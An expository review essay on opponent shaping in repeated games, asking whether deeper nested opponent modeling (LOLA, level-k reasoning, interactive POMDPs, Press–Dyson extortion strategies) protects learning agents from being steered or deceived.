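# Does deeper opponent modeling protect learning agents from being shaped?

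## The question, the games and what would count as protection

Opponent shaping is a way of playing a repeated game against someone who learns. The shaper chooses its actions partly for the immediate payoff and partly to influence what the other player learns, so that the other player's later choices benefit the shaper more. Most current work comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error while interacting with one another, though game theorists and experimental economists have long studied closely related problems. In this literature, "opponent" means the other player, friendly or not.

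An obvious defense for an agent that others can steer in this way is to model whoever is steering it. But the shaper can also model the learner's modeling, and it isn't clear that the agent that models more deeply does better.

The usual test bed is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two players meet round after round, and in each round both choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave the game these payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

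| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player's payoff rises by 1 if they defect instead of cooperating, whatever the other player does. It rises by 2 if the other player cooperates instead of defecting, whatever the player's own move.

Suppose one player, the shaper, follows a fixed rule. It defects if the other player, the learner, defected last round, and cooperates with probability 5/7 if the learner cooperated. The learner starts out defecting and adjusts its play in small steps toward whatever raises its payoff. Each time it cooperates, it gives up 1 for a 5/7 chance of a cooperative reply worth 2, or about 1.43 on average. Every step toward cooperation therefore raises its payoff, and it ends up cooperating all the time, while the shaper still defects in two rounds out of seven on average. The learner averages −1.57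 a round and the shaper −0.71, which is better than the −1 the shaper would get if both players always cooperated.

The rule is one of the "extortion" strategies that Press and Dyson (2012) derived algebraically in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. They had no general proof that a player who adjusts its play to raise its own score always gives in to extortion, but it did in every simulation they tried.

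The learner made no mistake at any step and finished better off than if both players had kept defecting, so what counts as protecting it needs a careful definition.

### Learners, shapers and depth

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a learning agent is any agent that changes its policy in response to what it experiences. The simplest kind is the naive learner, which treats the other players as a fixed part of its environment. Foerster and colleagues write its update as

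θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' policy parameters, V₁ is the learner's expected long-run payoff, δ is a step size, and the gradient ∇ covers only the learner's own parameters. The learner moves in the direction that would help it most if the other player stayed put. The other player may well not stay put, and nothing in the formula allows for that. The definition has lasted: Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, still use it, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) carries it over to language models that update their weights after each episode of play.

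Opponent modeling means forming a model of another player's policy, beliefs or learning rule and acting on it. Depth is the number of nested steps in the model, so "A models B modeling A" is deeper than "A models B". Shaping means choosing one's behavior to steer another agent's learning in a desired direction. An agent can do this with a detailed model of the learner or with hardly any model.

The shaper's rule in the example depends only on the previous round. Any such policy can be described by five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The extortioner's rule is tit-for-tat, except that it responds to cooperation by defecting with probability 2/7.

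A learner with such a short memory would not escape the scheme by remembering more rounds. Press and Dyson proved that, against a player who looks back one round, a player with a longer memory produces exactly the scores that some one-round policy would have produced.

### Two ladders

Depth can refer to two quite different kinds of reasoning. One might call them the ladder of choices and the ladder of learning.

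The ladder of choices is about what the other player will do next. Its standard version is level-k reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't reason strategically and might pick at random. At each higher level k, a player assumes that everyone else is at level k-1 and plays what does best against them. Schipper and Zhou (2024), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, point out that nobody has to play at level 0. Level 0 is better read as the belief that level-1 players hold about others. In the cognitive hierarchy variant, a player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, not just the one directly below.

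An example from the economist Oskar Morgenstern (1928), which Schipper and Zhou borrow, shows how extra steps on this ladder can help or hurt. Sherlock Holmes is fleeing Moriarty on the train to Dover, which stops once on the way. If Moriarty simply races to Dover, Holmes should get off at the stop. If Moriarty foresees that and goes to the stop, Holmes should ride on to Dover. But if Holmes reasons that far and Moriarty has simply raced to Dover, Holmes is caught, because he is three steps ahead of Moriarty when he needs to be exactly one. Self-driving cars can have the same weakness. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*, warn that a car reasoning at a fixed level can decide badly when the other driver isn't at the level it assumed, so they have their car infer the level from the driver's behavior.

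The ladder of learning is about how the other player's policy will change. The naive learner stands at the bottom, since it assumes no change. A step up, an agent works out where a naive opponent's next update will take it. Some early methods stopped at that point and best responded to the predicted policy. A shaper also takes into account that its own play affects the update. In symbols, it maximizes

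V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂, the opponent's next learning step, itself depends on θ₁. Foerster and colleagues' method, usually shortened to LOLA, does this for one anticipated step of a naive opponent. Higher still, an agent assumes that its opponent is anticipating too.

A learner can move up the ladder of choices without moving up the ladder of learning, as the extortion example shows. If the learner knows exactly how the shaper will choose, including the 5/7, it works out that its best response is to cooperate every time. A good model of the shaper's choices therefore leads the learner to concede faster. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar experiment, in which an opponent saw the shaper's next policy and had a thousand optimization steps to find the best reply before each episode. The shaper, which had learned its behavior by trial and error,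 still averaged −0.71.

A shaper doesn't need a deep model of its opponent either. The extortioner's rule contains no beliefs about anyone, and Press and Dyson remark that once it is in place, the player using it has nothing more to do.

One-shot games are also a poor test of whether deeper modeling protects against shaping. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, every player from level 1 upward defects, because defecting is the best response to any move. Most experiments on how deeply people reason also use games played once, where the other side has no learning to shape. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts algorithms into five categories of rising sophistication, from those that ignore the other player's changes to those with a "theory of mind". It puts level-k and cognitive hierarchy in the top category, but lists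 both as designed for one-shot games against opponents who don't adapt. Foerster and colleagues criticize opponent-modeling methods more broadly because they "do not address the learning dynamics of opponents".

The separation isn't perfect, because the survey also covers a model called sophisticated experience-weighted attraction, in which some players learn from experience while others forecast that learning and respond to the forecast. That puts the model on the ladder of learning, though researchers had studied it only in games of fewer than ten rounds. The term "theory of mind" also has two meanings here. In the survey it means nested reasoning about strategies. Press and Dyson use it to mean that a player believes the other can change its strategy in response to the player's own actions. Someone could therefore do a lot of nested reasoning without having a theory of mind in Press and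 Dyson's sense.

### Benchmarks

A best response is the strategy that earns a player most, taking the other players' strategies as given. When every player is best responding to the rest, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma played once has a single equilibrium, in which both players defect. When the game is repeated without end, it has infinitely many, including one where both always defect and average −2 and one where both play tit-for-tat and average −1. Telling a learner to "play the equilibrium" therefore doesn't specify which one to play, and much of what a shaper gains or loses depends on which equilibrium the pair moves toward.

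The Stackelberg value is the most a player can get by committing to a fixed strategy to which the other player best responds. With these payoffs it is −0.5, and a shaper can approach it by changing one probability in the extortion example. If the shaper answers cooperation with cooperation with probability q, which was 5/7 in the example, then cooperating loses the learner 1 and gains it 2q on average. The learner therefore does better by cooperating as long as q is above one half. With q just above one half, the learner still cooperates every round and the shaper defects in almost half of them, so the average payoffs are close to −0.5 for the shaper and −2 for the learner. No commitment can give the shaper more than −0.5, because the learner would then get less than −2 and could do better by defecting forever.

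### Four tests of protection

In the weakest sense, a learner is protected if its average payoff is at least its security level, the highest average it can guarantee however the other player behaves. In the prisoner's dilemma this level is −2, which the learner can guarantee by always defecting.

A second test compares the learner's payoff with the payoff from mutual defection. Two naive learners playing each other end up defecting, at −1.99 each in Foerster and colleagues' runs, so the test shows roughly whether being shaped has made the learner worse off. The mutual-defection payoff equals the guaranteed minimum in games like this one, but not in every game. In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, two players who both drive straight lose 100 each, while a player who always swerves never loses more than 1, so a learner could pass this test and still lose far more than it had to.

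Protection could also mean an equal share, where the shaper doesn't end up with more than the learner. Or it could mean only that the learner limits the shaper to the Stackelberg value, so that the shaper gains no more from facing a learner than it would from facing an agent that best responds immediately. The learner in the extortion example passes every test except equal share.

These criteria don't run in order from lenient to strict. Against a naive learner, Lu and colleagues' shaper averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14. The learner just about held its shaper to the Stackelberg value, but still scored less than it could have secured by always defecting. The shaper achieved this without committing to a fixed policy. It played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then switched back and forth between an extortion-like policy and plain defection, and the learner's updates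 were too small to keep up.

In other games, shapers get well above the Stackelberg value. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (Overman, 2026) cites a result by Deng and colleagues that a planning opponent's surplus over the Stackelberg benchmark can grow in proportion to the length of the game against "mean-based" learners, roughly those that favor the action with the highest average payoff so far. The surplus is much smaller against learners with low swap regret, which would have gained little by consistently replacing each action they played with some other one. This protection comes from how they learn and doesn't require opponent modeling.

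An agent that always defects passes all four tests. It never falls below −2, never earns less than its opponent, and never lets the opponent above −2. It can't learn, so nobody can shape it, but it also never gets −1. Any claim that depth protects a learner therefore has to include what the learner earned, because on protection alone, always defecting may beat deeper opponent modeling.

Shaping can also benefit the learner. When Foerster and colleagues matched a naive learner with a LOLA agent, the learner averaged −1.54, up from −1.99 against another naive learner. The LOLA agent gained more, averaging −1.28. Lee and colleagues present shaping mainly as a way for self-interested learners to escape bad outcomes, but add that agents can also use it to exploit others. A defense that blocked all influence would prevent the gains as well as the exploitation.

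### What the answer could be

The hopeful answer is that depth makes a learner robust. Press and Dyson lean toward this answer when they write that only a player with a theory of mind can do better than give in to extortion. Lu and colleagues likewise suggest that an agent aware that its extortioner can change policy could punish it until it does. Both suggestions depend on the shaper responding to the learner. If it doesn't respond, holding out lowers the learner's payoff and achieves nothing. To support the hopeful answer, an experiment would have to raise a learner's depth, keep everything else the same, and show that it passes more of the tests while still earning well. The choice of shapers matters a great deal, because surviving a fixed set of older algorithms is weaker evidence than it looks. Lee and colleagues trained their agent to maximize its own return over a lifetime of play,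 but they didn't take that as evidence of robustness against opponents trained specifically to beat it, and they added a stage of training against such exploiters.

Another possibility is a regress, in which each added step of opponent modeling beats the one beneath it. LOLA assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant" because each agent assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. An agent can correct the assumption by modeling its opponent as a LOLA agent, but then that opponent's own model is wrong, and so on. If there is a regress, the advantage from each added step shouldn't fade. It would count against a regress if the gains ran out after a step or two, or if the agents could find assumptions about each other's updates that are both correct.

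Alternatively, depth may only move the weakness, because a deeper model contains more assumptions that can be wrong, such as the opponent's learning rule, its step size, how far ahead it plans, or what level it reasons at. Foerster and colleagues tested their method, LOLA, against attackers that follow gradients, but they thought attackers using global search might find ways to exploit it unless LOLA was itself an equilibrium among learning rules. Evidence of a moved weakness would be a learner that resists the shapers its model covers but loses to one that breaks an assumption without reasoning any more deeply.

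When a deeper learner loses, the defeat alone doesn't show whether this is a regress, in which the winner stood one step higher, or a relocated weakness, in which the winner was outside what the loser's model covered. The two can be hard to tell apart with shapers like those of Lu and colleagues, which learn by trial over their opponents' whole training runs and have no obvious place on either ladder.

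## Theory of nested beliefs and why a finite model can be outflanked

An agent's play can change during a game just because its beliefs change, and another player who can predict those changes can steer them. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced the interactive POMDP, a widely used framework for studying this. An agent in this framework predicts the other player's next choice from that player's beliefs, and also predicts how its own moves will change those beliefs. But it assumes that every reasoning opponent always follows Bayes' rule, so it doesn't consider that one might update its beliefs differently.

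### Beliefs about beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes a single agent that can't directly see the state of its surroundings. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, revises the probabilities after every action and observation, and picks the action with the highest expected reward, including later rewards. The standard example is a contestant facing two doors. One hides a prize worth 10, and the other hides a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. Listening for a growl carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. With one move left, the contestant should open a door only if they are at least 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one.

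Now suppose a second contestant can open doors too, and the tiger moves at random whenever anyone opens one. An ordinary POMDP can treat the second contestant only as noise, much as a naive learner does. In an interactive POMDP, the first contestant is uncertain about both where the tiger is and what kind of agent the second contestant is. Some candidate models of the second contestant are plain rules of behavior, such as "chooses each action with equal probability". Others include beliefs, preferences and the ability to choose rationally. The nesting starts when those beliefs are about the first contestant.

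Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that exact solutions with unlimited nesting aren't computable in general, so they build the levels of nesting from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about its physical surroundings. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, and so on. In their version, an agent can consider opponents at every level below its own.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter hierarchy, in which an agent of depth k assumes that its opponent has depth exactly k−1. Depths start at −1, so each is one less than the number of nested steps. An agent of depth −1 only reacts. An agent of depth 0 tries to work out what kind of reactive agent it is facing, and an agent of depth 1 models a depth-0 opponent. The rest of this section uses this numbering.

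After each move, the agent updates its belief in every possible opponent type θ:

new belief in θ ∝ P(observed action | θ, history) × old belief in θ.

From depth 1 upward, θ includes what the opponent believes, so the agent also has to simulate how the opponent updates its beliefs in response to the agent's last move. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi rule out actions that directly alter another agent's mind, so the agent can change the opponent's beliefs only through what the opponent observes.

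That is enough for shaping. Alon and colleagues divide the effect of a change in policy into an immediate part and a delayed part, and the delayed part includes a chain of three factors:

(effect of my action on your beliefs) × (effect of your beliefs on your play) × (effect of your play on my future payoff).

They point out the kinship with LOLA, though an agent here anticipates a Bayesian update and not a gradient step.

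### A correct update toward a false belief

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each opponent type by the likelihood of the evidence, so a type that starts at zero stays at zero. In the strict hierarchy, a depth-k agent gives positive probability only to opponents of depth k−1 (plus, in some versions, a few simple types such as one that acts at random). An opponent of depth k or more therefore always has probability zero. The agent's probabilities must still add up to one, so it spreads them over types that are all wrong. Even if it calculates correctly, it can become almost certain of whichever wrong type best fits the evidence.

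If an agent adds a level to its model, an opponent can still model one level deeper. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi trace the problem to self-reference. An agent that was optimal against everyone would have to model opponents that model it, including its ability to model them. They compare the impossibility of such an agent to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem.

Alon and colleagues use a repeated ultimatum game to show how a deeper player can take advantage of the gap. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. They split the money as offered if the receiver accepts, and neither gets anything if it refuses.

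The receiver has depth 0 and considers three types of reactive sender. One makes random offers. The other two bargain, raising their offer after a refusal and lowering it after an acceptance, and they differ in how much they insist on keeping for themselves (0.1 or 0.5). Against a bargaining sender, the receiver does best by refusing low offers until the sender won't go any higher. A random sender's next offer doesn't depend on the answer, so the receiver gains nothing by refusing and accepts whatever it is offered. The opening offer usually reveals the type, since bargaining senders start close to zero.

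A depth-1 sender can foresee this, so it opens with a fairly generous offer. Suppose that a bargaining sender would open with 0.3 once in a thousand games. A random sender does so once in eleven. A receiver that began by treating the three types as equally likely would then be about 98% sure that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. A run of low offers doesn't look suspicious, because a random sender is as likely to produce that run as any other. In the simulations, the receiver considered a random sender more likely through all 12 rounds. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's threshold.

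Against a reactive sender, this receiver's opponent model lets it push the offers up, so the receiver isn't simply less capable than one without a model. But the deeper sender exploits that model, in particular the receiver's conclusion that refusing a random sender is pointless.

### Refusing without understanding

Alon and colleagues propose a defense, the ℵ-IPOMDP (read "aleph-IPOMDP"), that keeps the receiver's opponent modeling at the same shallow depth. The defense adds a test of whether any opponent type on the receiver's list could plausibly have produced what the receiver has observed, and a fallback for when none could have.

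For each type, the receiver simulates 200 versions of the game so far. It compresses the actual sequence of offers with gzip, a file compressor, and checks whether the sequence shrinks about as much as the simulated ones do. A long run of identical low offers shrinks too much to look random. The receiver also checks whether its total earnings fall within the range the simulations produced. It permanently rules out any type that fails either check. Once it has ruled out every type, it stops acting on its beliefs and refuses all further offers.

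Refusing every offer costs the receiver money too, so it is useful only as a deterrent, like holding out against an extortioner. It can deter a depth-1 sender, which can foresee the refusals and adjust its offers to avoid them, but not a random sender, which doesn't react to refusals.

Alon and colleagues also tried a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, which then applies for 12 rounds. The row player may know which table it is, but the column player never does, and neither sees any winnings until the end. In the first table, the row player wins these amounts:

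| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |

In the second table, Left and Middle trade places, and so do the two entries under Right.

A row player who knows that the first table applies, and who expects the column player to choose at random, plays Top because it earns 2 on average, while Bottom earns 2/3. If the second table applied, it would play Bottom. A depth-0 column player therefore infers from Top that the first table applies, and answers with Middle, which loses nothing. A depth-1 row player exploits that inference by opening with Bottom. The column player then concludes that the second table applies, where Left would be safe, and loses 4 each time it plays Left.

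A depth-2 column player recognizes the bluff and chooses Right, which earns it 2 per round against Bottom. The depth-1 row player can't model such an opponent, so it treats the unexpected choices as noise and doesn't change its play. With the defense, it detects that the column player isn't behaving like a depth-0 player and switches to Top, the row with the better worst case. The column player's best response is then Middle, which gives both players 0.

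The payoffs per round to the agent with the defense look like this:

| Agent and opponent | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver against a deceptive sender that insists on 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.2 at the best settings, less than half the undefended payoff at the worst |
| Receiver against a deceptive sender that insists on 0.5 | about 0.1 | above 0.1 only with both checks at their mildest |
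| Receiver against a truly random sender | 0.5 | about 0.4 at mild settings, lower at strict ones |
| Depth-1 row player against a depth-2 column player | −2 | 0 |

Alon and colleagues emphasize fairness, and at one setting the defense cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a higher payoff. Against the greedier sender, most settings left both sides poorer, because the sender would rather trigger the refusals than make offers that lose it money.

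The other problem is false alarms. The receiver ends up wrongly accusing a random sender a little under half the time at the mildest settings, and close to always at strict ones. Much of this comes from the design. Even at the mildest setting, the earnings check accepts only the middle 80% of simulated totals, so a truly random sender fails any single check about one time in five. The receiver checks after every round and never restores a type it has ruled out.

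Committing to a minimum offer might work better for the receiver than the detector in this game. If the receiver refused every offer below 0.4 and the sender knew it, both deceptive senders would still gain by offering 0.4, since each could keep 0.6. Against a random sender, the receiver would average about 0.445, because it would lose only the lowest offers. The receiver would need no beliefs about the sender's depth, but it would need some idea of how much senders insist on keeping, because a minimum set too high would earn it nothing from a greedy sender.

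The zero-sum result is cleaner, but it doesn't depend much on opponent modeling either. A row player who knows that the first table applies can guarantee 0 by playing Top from the first round. The detector also lets the player try to exploit weaker opponents and return to safe play once a stronger one appears.

Alon and colleagues concede that a deeper agent can predict exactly when the detector will fire if it has an accurate model of the defended agent. An earlier version of the paper, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, calls the defense "just another opponent structure" for deeper agents to manipulate. The deceptive senders in the experiments already do this. They still pose as random, but they vary their offers and raise some to stay within the detector's limits for as long as this benefits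 them.

The defense is still useful despite this concession. To pass the earnings check, a sender of any depth has to let the receiver earn roughly what it would have earned with a random sender. Extra depth might help a sender exploit the check's full tolerance or time its betrayal for the last round, but it doesn't increase that tolerance. Alon and colleagues expect the defense to hold up against deeper deceivers in the ultimatum game, but leave testing this to future work.

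### What depth costs

Giving a shallow agent more depth seems a natural way to make it harder to mislead. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, using the same ultimatum game with 20 simulated runs for each pairing. A depth-2 receiver saw through the depth-1 sender's pretense. It also deceived the sender by refusing low offers to appear more demanding than it was, which reduced the sender's advantage.

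The extra depth hurt the receiver against simpler senders. The depth-2 receiver knows that a clever sender might pretend to be random, so it needed about five rounds to accept that a truly random sender was random, where a depth-0 receiver needed about two. It did worse against the reactive bargainers. Their very low opening offers don't fit what it expects from depth-1 senders, so it mistook them for random senders and accepted most of their offers. Because these bargainers raise their offers only after a refusal, the receiver never saw the evidence that would have corrected its mistake, and it got less than it could have by refusing.

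When the senders' choices were much noisier, the depth-2 receiver made a different mistake and took a random sender for a depth-1 sender acting erratically. The paper calls this over-mentalizing, which means reading more strategy into behavior than is there, and suggests it as a mechanism for paranoia in people. The simulations don't test this on patients.

The strict hierarchy limits how far this counts against depth itself. The depth-2 receiver fails with the reactive bargainers because its list of possible opponents leaves them out, and an agent built as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe would have included them. An agent that considers all lower levels could still be slow to recognize a simple opponent, since it has more explanations to rule out, but it could eventually do so.

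de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, simulated agents that are flexible in this way. Their zero-order agents track how often the opponent makes each move, first-order agents model an opponent who does that, and so on up to fourth order. Each agent makes predictions at all the orders available to it and keeps a running confidence in each. Its confidence in a higher order grows only when that order is right and the lower orders of reasoning about the opponent are wrong, which makes it less likely to overestimate the opponent.

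The agents played four zero-sum games, three of them variants of rock–paper–scissors. In ordinary rock–paper–scissors, pairs of agents played 20 games in a row, and the researchers averaged the scores over 500 series for each combination of learning speeds. First-order agents clearly beat zero-order agents, and second-order agents clearly beat first-order ones. Third-order agents won only narrowly against second-order agents, and a fast-learning third-order agent could lose to a slow-learning second-order one. When fourth-order agents played third-order agents, the faster learner usually won, regardless of its order.

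Deep reasoning gave much the same result in a version of rock-paper-scissors with five moves, each beaten by exactly one other. This suggests that its limited benefit isn't just due to the original game having too few moves. With three moves, if level 0 plays rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock again. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-Based Models for Higher-Order Theory of Mind*, also found diminishing returns beyond second order in a trading game with more room for mutual gain.

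Learning speed also affected vulnerability. A first-order agent won almost every round against a zero-order agent when both learned quickly, because a fast learner relies heavily on the opponent's latest move, which makes it predictable. A slow learner was harder to beat. Slowing a zero-order agent's updates could therefore provide some of the protection of deeper modeling, though an agent that doesn't learn at all loses nearly every round.

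Evolutionary models also cast doubt on whether deeper reasoning should win out. Stahl (1993), in *Evolution of Smart_n Players*, let types with different levels of reasoning spread according to how well they did, and smarter types didn't necessarily drive out a simpler type that happened to play the right strategy. Mohlin (2012), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind*, found that lower and higher level-k types can coexist under plausible conditions. Simpler types can survive because payoffs depend on a player's actions, not the reasoning behind them. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, level 1 already defects, so deeper types gain nothing from their extra reasoning and do worse if it carries a fitness penalty.

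The computation required grows quickly with the depth of nesting. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi estimate that an agent considering up to M models at each of l levels must solve roughly M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, going from depth two to depth four raises that number from about 100 to about 10,000.

Modeling others deeply enough to recognize a deceiver doesn't always protect an agent either. Piazza and colleagues (2023) studied agents that communicate and can use theory of mind to judge whether others are deceiving them. According to Alon and colleagues' summary, deceivers still thrived when they could exploit static play, learning biases or irrationality. Those are weaknesses in how the victim acts and learns, which a better model of the deceiver doesn't necessarily remove.

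### Does the deeper agent have to win?

Alon and colleagues write that the imbalance between shallow and deep agents "cannot be solved directly", and that agents with less depth are "doomed to be manipulated". The logical results support the narrower claim that no agent can have a correct and complete model of every opponent that might be modeling it. It doesn't follow that a deeper opponent can exploit this gap in every game, or that a shallow agent can't recognize a particular trick.

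The framework of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allows for such recognition. Their agents can include plain behavioral rules among their models, and "opens generously, then turns stingy" is such a rule. A depth-0 receiver with that rule on its list could identify the depth-1 sender's trick without understanding the reasoning behind it. The sender could respond with a different script, so no finite list protects the receiver completely. But the new script must be both profitable and missing from the list, and each added rule removes one such option. The claim that the imbalance has no direct solution therefore holds for agents that know only the levels below them, but it is too strong for agents that can also learn patterns of behavior.

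A shallow agent can also sometimes ignore the evidence a deeper agent manipulates. In the buyer–seller game of *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023), savvy buyers act to reveal less about what they want, and suspicious sellers learn to reinterpret or discard the buyers' signals. Discarding a signal blocks that route for manipulation but also loses any honest information the signal carried.

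Mixing over levels, as in a cognitive hierarchy, is a partial solution, which Alon and colleagues suggest as an extension of their own model. It addresses over-mentalizing, because the agent can discover that its opponent is simple, but it doesn't help against opponents above the top level. To handle those, the agent would have to give some weight to opponents it can't simulate, in practice by adding a catch-all hypothesis such as "something I don't understand", and it would need a policy for that case. The ℵ-IPOMDP is one attempt at such a policy.

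Bayesian learning may also correct itself over time. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that players who update by Bayes' rule and best respond come to play approximately an equilibrium in a repeated game. However, they assume that the players' initial beliefs do not rule out how the others actually play, and a finite hierarchy does not guarantee this when the opponent reasons at a deeper level. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi find the result encouraging but leave open whether it applies to their agents. Even if it does, twelve rounds may be too few for it to help.

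Equilibrium reasoning avoids the hierarchy because the player doesn't try to reason one level deeper than the opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, this fully protects a player who can compute its equilibrium strategy, because that strategy guarantees the value of the game against an opponent of any depth. In de Weerd and colleagues' games, a player who chooses at random in the right proportions gets zero on average whatever the opponent does, but it also never exploits anyone. De Weerd and colleagues note that random play earned only an average score in rock–paper–scissors programming contests, while the program that won in 2000 looked for patterns in its opponents' moves and allowed for the possibility that they were doing the same.

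In games where the players' interests partly overlap, equilibrium reasoning offers much less. There can be many equilibria to choose among, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also object that an equilibrium doesn't determine what a player should do when the other departs from it. Finding an equilibrium by reasoning alone also requires a lot of shared knowledge about how everyone will play.

Deeper opponent modeling can give the receiver little protection in the ultimatum game. Suppose both players care only about money and both know it. In the last round, the receiver should accept any positive offer. Refusing in the second-to-last round therefore can't improve the final offer, so the receiver should accept any positive offer then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A sender who reasons this way never needs to offer more than 0.1, which is about what the deceived receiver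 was getting. In other equilibria, the receiver gets more because the sender expects it to refuse low offers, but the sender needs some reason to believe that the receiver would actually refuse them.

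## Theory of extortion against a player who adapts

Extortion in the iterated prisoner's dilemma raises much the same problem of making a refusal believable, though showing why takes some algebra.

*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* points out that even before Press and Dyson's result, the folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, implied that one player does better than the other in most equilibria of a long enough prisoner's dilemma. Press and Dyson added a family of simple rules under which a player never gets less than its opponent and can get much more.

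### How the rule works

A player who looks back only one round can force the two average payoffs to satisfy

(own payoff − P) = χ × (opponent's payoff − P),

where P is the payoff of mutual defection, −2 here, and χ (chi) is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, the extortioner gains three times as much over mutual defection as its opponent does.

To build such a rule, start from "repeat my last move", which means cooperating with probability 1 after cooperating and 0 after defecting. Then change each probability by φ × (own gain − χ × opponent's gain), where φ (phi) is a small positive number and both gains are last round's payoffs measured from −2. With χ = 3 and φ = 0.1, this gives:

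| Last round (extortioner, opponent) | Own gain | Opponent's gain | Own gain − 3 × opponent's | Change | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 | 2 | −7 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 2 | −1 | 5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson's proof that the rule works sets a determinant to zero, so they named the wider family "zero-determinant" strategies. A shorter argument is that the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling over a long game, so the changes in the table must average zero. Each change is 0.1 times (own gain − 3 × opponent's gain), so the quantity in parentheses must also average zero, which is the equation above.

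This argument holds however the opponent chooses its moves. The opponent can switch strategies every round, remember the whole game or reason about the extortioner to any depth, and the averages will still satisfy the equation. The opponent can only influence the size of the two gains.

If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner averages −5/7 and the opponent −11/7, as in the first section's example. These are 9/7 and 3/7 more than the −2 each would get from mutual defection. If the opponent always defects, the extortioner soon starts defecting too and never stops, so both average −2.

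φ does not affect these averages. When χ = 3, φ can be at most 1/7, and at 1/7 the rule becomes the variant of tit-for-tat from the first section.

A greedier extortioner gets more from a fully cooperative opponent. Its gain is 3χ/(1 + 2χ) and the opponent's is 3/(1 + 2χ). With χ = 10, they average about −0.57 and −1.86. As χ grows, the extortioner's average payoff approaches its Stackelberg value of −0.5.

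### Why a learner gives in

Suppose a learner has been defecting every round and tries one cooperative move against the extortioner in the table. The move costs it 1. The extortioner cooperates in reply half the time, and after each cooperative move it cooperates again with probability 0.3, even though the learner has gone back to defecting. This gives an average of 5/7 of a cooperative move, as with the simpler rule in the first section, so the learner's average net gain is 3/7. The learner has to count the next few rounds to see this gain, because it sees only a loss in the round where it cooperates.

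*Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (Mirani and McAvoy, 2021) explains that Chen and Zinger later proved, as Press and Dyson had not, that the learner always goes on from there to full cooperation. The proof requires the pair's total payoff when only one player cooperates to fall between their totals for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Here it is −3, between −4 and −2, so the condition holds. Chen and Zinger showed that raising any of the learner's four cooperation probabilities never lowers its payoff, whatever the other three are. Whichever payoff-increasing path the learner takes, it can't get stuck short of full cooperation.

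*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) extended the proof to learners that care less about later rounds. With these payoffs, a rule of this kind exists only if each round counts more than half as much as the one before.

Learners do get stuck in other settings, but this does little to help them. Mirani and McAvoy found a strategy based on the previous round, outside the zero-determinant family, against which about 61% of the learner's starting points led to constant defection. The learner then earned 1.06 a round, when cooperating would have earned it 2.57. Its opponent lost even more, but the learner thwarted it only by learning badly. When Mirani and McAvoy made the learner's moves slightly error-prone, it reached its best payoff in every run, though sometimes after a long delay.

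### Refusing the offer

A learner of this kind treats the extortioner's rule as fixed. A player with a theory of mind, in Press and Dyson's sense, thinks the extortioner might change the rule, and can therefore treat it as an offer in which the extortioner takes three quarters of the gains. The player accepts by cooperating and refuses by defecting, which is why Press and Dyson say the game has become an ultimatum game.

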